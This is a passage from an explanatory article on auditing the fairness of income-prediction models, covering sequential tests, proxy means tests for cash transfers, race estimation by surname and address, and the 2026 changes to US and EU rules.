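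Chugg's team compared the betting method with permutation tests, which shuffle people's group labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. They used ACS data, credit card defaults and health insurance records. Without a correction, repeated permutation tests occasionally found a real gap sooner, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. With the halving correction, they were usually slower than the betting method.

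On the census data, the team also switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test still stayed within its false-alarm limit, while even the corrected permutation tests sometimes had false-alarm rates above 10%, the highest limit in the experiment. The betting test's guarantee holds when either the population or the model changes, but the test may miss a gap that opens and soon closes.

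Few real models have a gap of exactly zero, so the basic test will reject almost any of them given enough data. The auditor can instead set a tolerance *ε*, such as five points, and multiply the wealth by 1 + *λ*(*d* − *ε*). A second gambler bets in the opposite direction, and the test rejects the model if either gambler's wealth reaches 40, rather than 20. To test five groups for exact equality, the auditor can put them in a list and run four games, one between each pair of neighbours, with a limit of 80 in each.

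An outside auditor may have to pay for or negotiate every query to a model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts sequential testing to try to reach a reliable conclusion with as few queries as possible. Some systems reveal scores as well as decisions, but testing the scores is only a proxy for testing the decisions.

### From an alarm to a retrained model

After an alarm, the auditor should first rule out a fault in the data, such as a new occupation code that was not in the model's training data, because retraining is not always the right response. If the mix of people has changed but the features still predict income as before, new decision thresholds or a reweighted training set may be enough. If the relation between the features and income has changed, the developer needs recent labelled records from the affected place, and perhaps a new feature, before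 retraining can help.

A retrained model can also have a wider gap than the old one. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* recommends running both models on the same new people, whom the developer has not used for training or for any decision about updating. Over *T* periods, the measured effect is:

*D* = average over the *T* periods of (|gap of the retrained model| − |gap of the old model|)

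A negative *D* means that retraining narrowed the gap on average. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

This comparison requires a lot of data. In one simulated setting, the study ran 2,000 audits of true positive rates, each with ten periods of 1,250 people, and ignored changes of less than half a point. With the usual bootstrap interval, 1,919 audits were inconclusive, 78 reached the right conclusion and three reached the wrong one. A different interval, constructed from the same data, gave 376 right conclusions and 43 wrong ones. Thirteen of those 43 reported a reduction that had not happened. Even with 20,000 people per period, the usual interval gave the right answer in only 57% of audits.

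Small gaps are also hard to measure because the formula uses absolute values, so a chance difference in either direction counts as a gap. Suppose the old model identifies 50% of high earners in both groups, while the retrained one identifies 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. Retraining has widened the gap by five points. With 2,000 high earners from the first group and 500 from the second in each period, chance gives the old model a measured gap of two points on average, so the audit will find an increase of about three points instead of five. Averaging over more periods makes this wrong answer look more precise, so the auditor should publish each group's rates for both models as well as the change in the gap.

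## Auditing income predictors in real use

Most of the experiments described so far used models that nobody relies on to make decisions. Fabris and colleagues, who saw little social use in the UCI Adult task, advise scepticism about sweeping real-world claims based on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. Ding and colleagues also limit ACSIncome to comparing methods and fairness criteria, and only for the United States, whereas social scientists use census data to study inequality itself.

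A realistic task does not guarantee better data. Fabris and colleagues class the tasks in COMPAS and German Credit as realistic, but the COMPAS label records whether police arrested someone again, which depends partly on where police patrol. German Credit covers only people who received loans from one bank between 1973 and 1975. UCI Adult, by contrast, comes from a survey designed to represent the US population.

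Another of Ding's tasks, which seems closer to public policy, is to predict public health insurance coverage. Its label records who is covered, not who needs coverage or qualifies for it. If many eligible people in one group never enrol, an accurate model will predict that they aren't covered.

Some governments and lenders do estimate poverty or income with statistical models, usually because they cannot easily check what applicants earn.

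### How a proxy means test works

In many developing countries, most poor people work informally and have no payslips or tax returns. A government that wants to give cash only to poor households may use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from facts that an official can check. The proxies here are signs of poverty, though some of them may also carry information about a protected attribute. The usual procedure is:

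1. Interviewers visit a sample of households and record in detail what each one consumes, along with simpler facts such as its size, its appliances and the schooling of its head.
2. Analysts fit a regression that predicts consumption per person from the simpler facts, usually on a logarithmic scale.
3. Officials collect only the simpler facts from households that apply for aid, and calculate a prediction for each.
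4. The programme pays households with a prediction below a cut-off, or starts with the lowest and continues until the money runs out.

Here is an invented formula for monthly consumption per person in dollars:

ln(consumption) = 4.6 + 0.30 × secondary schooling + 0.25 × fridge + 0.20 × concrete floor − 0.12 × number of children

A family with a fridge, a concrete floor, three children and no secondary schooling has a total of 4.69, which gives a prediction of about $109. With a cut-off of $100, the family gets nothing. Without the fridge, the prediction would be $85 and the family would qualify. The formula gives the same result whether the family bought the fridge or received it from a relative.

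### Wrongful exclusion and inclusion

The wrongful exclusion rate is the share of poor households that do not get aid. It is the same as the false positive rate in the census task, because the formula predicts that these households are better off than they are. The wrongful inclusion rate is the share of recipients who are not poor. Suppose a programme has 300 grants for 1,000 households, 300 of which are poor:

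| | Rural | Urban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Poor households | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Poor households that get aid | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Other households that get aid | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Wrongful exclusion | 25% | 60% | 37% |
| Wrongful inclusion | 35% | 43% | 37% |

The two total rates are equal because there are as many grants as poor households, so each poor household that is missed means one grant goes to a household that is not poor. If there were only 150 grants, even a perfect formula would exclude half of the poor households. An auditor should therefore subtract this unavoidable exclusion before attributing the rest to the formula.

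The total also hides that poor urban households are more than twice as likely as poor rural ones to miss out. This could happen if few rural homes have electricity, because the lack of a fridge would then make almost every rural household look poor. Comparing only the share of households that get aid (46% rural, 14% urban) would not show how many poor urban families the programme misses.

A regression also tends to overestimate the consumption of the very poorest. If it explains a share *R*² of the variation in log consumption, the average prediction for households at a given true level is approximately:

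average + *R*² × (true level − average)

If *R*² is 0.5 and average consumption is $150, households that actually consume $45 will have an average prediction of about $82, halfway between $45 and $150 on the log scale. Some of them will be placed above a cut-off even though their actual consumption is far below it.

*A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) found serious problems with proxy means tests in data from nine African countries. The tests helped to screen out people who were not poor, but they missed many who were, and did particularly badly at reaching the poorest. Even with a budget large enough to end poverty under perfect information, no method cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. Paying everyone the same amount, or using a simple demographic scorecard, worked as well as the tests or almost as well.

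In *Algorithmic Targeting of Social Policies* (2020), Noriega-Campero and colleagues estimated that replacing the standard formula with more flexible machine learning models could extend coverage to nearly a million more poor people in two developing countries at no extra cost. But both the existing systems and the new models produced disparities between groups unless the designers added explicit parity constraints. The local institutions the team interviewed disagreed on which fairness criterion to use. Researchers can study this problem with household poverty surveys from Colombia and Costa Rica, which Fabris and colleagues list among the datasets in fairness research.

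### The dispute over Jordan's cash transfers

In *Automated Neglect*, Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a cash-transfer programme in Jordan that ranked households using 57 indicators, including electricity and water use. Such indicators can mislead because a poor family with old appliances in a badly insulated home may use more electricity than a richer family in a modern flat.

The usual defence of targeting is that budgets are limited, so a payment to everyone would be too small to help the poorest much. Leaving the choice to local officials could also lead to favouritism. These are reasonable arguments for using a formula, but they do not justify any particular indicator. To test whether the formula needs electricity use, an auditor could refit it without that indicator and compare exclusion rates by group, using survey households whose total consumption is known. If the rates hardly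 change, the agency loses little by dropping an indicator that applicants consider unfair.

### Lenders' income estimates

US card issuers must consider whether an applicant can make the required payments. Under the official commentary to Regulation Z, they may rely on a statistically sound model that reasonably estimates the applicant's income or assets. Most mortgage lenders must use records such as payslips or tax returns to verify the income or assets they rely on. A model like those trained on ACSIncome therefore has a more obvious use in credit cards than in mortgages.

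A lender could not simply adopt the census features, though, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits credit scoring. According to the official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic that a statistically sound scoring system may use, and it must not count against elderly applicants. If the same limits apply to an income estimate that feeds into the score, a lender would have to remove three of ACSIncome's ten features: sex, race and marital status. It would also have good reason to remove two more, place of birth and relationship, as proxies for national origin and marital status.

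The commentary also makes lenders responsible for validating such a system on their own data and revalidating it often enough to keep it statistically sound. Good results on census records would not meet this requirement.

The three uses compare as follows:

| | Census income task | Proxy means test | Lender's income estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Workers who answered a survey | Households that apply for aid, including those without work | Applicants for credit |
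| What the model estimates | Whether personal income exceeds $50,000 | Household consumption or income per person | Personal or household income, usually in dollars |
| Benefit from a false answer | None | Aid | Credit |
| Harm if the estimate is too high | None | A poor family gets no aid | A borrower gets a loan they cannot afford |
| Whose true income the auditor knows | Everyone's, as reported | Survey households' only | Applicants whose income the lender checked |

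The proxy means test is closest to the census task because analysts fit both to survey records. But its cut-off is near the bottom of the income distribution, and many of the people it matters to most are missing from UCI Adult and ACSIncome because they did not work. Applicants may also hide a fridge or a second job, which survey respondents have less reason to do.

### Guessing race from a name and address

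Census records include race and sex, but many real applications do not. US lenders must ask for both on applications for most home loans but generally cannot ask on other applications. An auditor can instead estimate them. First names usually indicate sex fairly well. For race, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with where members of each race live:

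P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose a population contains only Black and White people, and 40% of those with an applicant's surname are Black. A Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, which is only roughly true.

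The simplest way to use these probabilities is to assign everyone to their most likely group. Mistakes then mix the groups together. If 20% of the people classified as Black are White, 10% of those classified as White are Black, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the lender's decisions, then:

measured gap = (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) × true gap

A true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 14.

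Misclassifying applicants' race can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose there are 100 Black applicants. Half live in mostly Black areas and have a 40% approval rate, and the other half live in mixed areas and have a 60% rate. All 900 White applicants live in mixed areas and have a 70% rate. The true gap is 20 points. If the method classifies everyone in the mixed areas as White, it compares a Black rate of 40% with a White rate of 69.5%, and the gap appears to be 29.5 points.

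An auditor can avoid assigning each person to a single group by counting the applicant in the earlier example as 0.73 of a Black person and 0.27 of a White person. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method estimates the gap between groups correctly on average if the probabilities are correct and race is unrelated to the decision among people with the same surname and area. But the method understates the gap if a lender treats Black applicants worse than their White neighbours with the same surname, which is the kind of direct discrimination an auditor would most want to find.

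### Reporting a range

Instead of assuming how race relates to decisions within an area, an auditor can calculate every gap that the data allow. If an area has *n* applicants, of whom *g* are Black and *a* get approval, the number of approved Black applicants must lie between:

max(0, *a* + *g* − *n*) and min(*a*, *g*)

Suppose two areas have 100 applicants each, all Black or White. In the first, 95 are Black and the lender approves 50 people. In the second, 5 are Black and it approves 70. The lender must have approved 45 to 50 Black applicants in the first area and 0 to 5 in the second. Overall, it approved 45% to 55% of Black applicants and 65% to 75% of White applicants. Since total approvals are fixed at 120, a higher Black rate means a lower White rate, so the gap is between 10 and 30 points. This range excludes zero, so the auditor has established a disparity without knowing any individual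 applicant's race.

If each area were half Black, the same approvals would be consistent with any gap from 80 points in favour of White applicants to 80 points in favour of Black applicants. Ranges like these are correct but often too wide to be useful. They also assume that the number of Black applicants in each area is known, when in practice it is estimated too. An auditor would usually learn more by asking a random sample of applicants for their race, where the law allows it, than by improving guesses based on names.

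Census microdata are of limited help in testing these methods because they contain no names and identify only large areas, while the methods work best with small neighbourhoods.

### Using sex as a stand-in for race

Developers who lack a protected attribute may also want to reduce a gap without measuring it. Gupta and colleagues tested one way to do this on UCI Adult. They trained a model without sex or race, corrected its scores separately for men and women, and checked whether this also made the results fairer by race. They then tested the reverse, correcting by race and checking whether the results became fairer by sex.

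They used two measures of fairness. Coverage error is the difference between the share of a group predicted to be high earners and the share who actually are. Equal opportunity error is the difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall one. Both are averages across groups, in percentage points, on test data:

| Groups used for the correction | Coverage error by sex | Coverage error by race | Equal opportunity error by sex | Equal opportunity error by race |
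|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Sex | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Race | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Correcting coverage by sex reduced the racial error almost as much as correcting it by race, and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. This surprised Gupta's team, since sex and race are only weakly related. One possible reason is that the original model was wrong in the same direction for most groups, so almost any correction would have helped. The correction by race also overfitted, removing all of the racial error in the training data but leaving 2.1 points on new people.

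The stand-in groups hardly improved equal opportunity. Correcting by sex reduced the racial error from 8.7 to 8.5 points, while tuning the same two corrections for accuracy alone reduced it to 8.1. Gupta and colleagues also warn that badly chosen stand-in groups can make a model less accurate and less fair.

The team could check the result only because UCI Adult records race. A company without that information would not know whether the method had worked.

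### US law in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Most gaps found in an audit are evidence of disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal laws passed by Congress.

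A year later, in April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending rule, Regulation B. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable, calls this the most significant change since the regulation took effect. Suppose a lender's model uses occupation and as a result approves fewer women. Under the old commentary, this could be illegal unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Under the new commentary, it is illegal only if the lender designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people by sex.

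The bureau's main argument is that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and has no wording about the effects of a practice. The Supreme Court relied on such wording when it recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Opponents of the change point to a 1976 Senate report, which said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decisions. The bureau replied that disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit, and that the law's wording is decisive anyway. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the proposal.

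Lenders still have reasons to audit. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers hiring, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. The legal reason to audit is weaker for benefits paid with federal money, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private parties cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI of the same act.

It is less clear how lenders may carry out these audits. Several lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also declined to say that a statistical imbalance alone cannot prove intentional discrimination, and left that question to the courts. The existing exception for formal self-tests of compliance remains.

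The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes aimed at underserved people. This makes separate decision thresholds by race or sex even harder to defend as a remedy.

The courts could still overturn the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July. The parties will submit their last written arguments in January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit in October. A lender that stops measuring disparities now may lack records if a court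 restores the old standard.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, or to help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. An income model used for either purpose could therefore be covered, though people may dispute whether a simple scoring formula counts as AI.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, document the system and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such systems. The act does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups, so companies have to justify their own choices. Separate EU laws already prohibit indirect racial discrimination, which resembles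 disparate impact, in areas including social protection and access to services.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force in July moved the date for credit scoring and public benefits to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market before the new duties apply generally come under them only if their design changes significantly.

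The amendment also deals with missing protected attributes. EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The original act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly needed the data to detect and correct bias. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a new Article 4a provides the legal basis for this, and Orrick describes the change as an extension of the earlier exception. Sex and age are not classed as especially sensitive, so an auditor does not need Article 4a to compare men with women. For ethnic origin, Article 4a may allow an auditor to use people's own answers instead of guessing from their names, but only if someone has collected those answers or can persuade people to give them.
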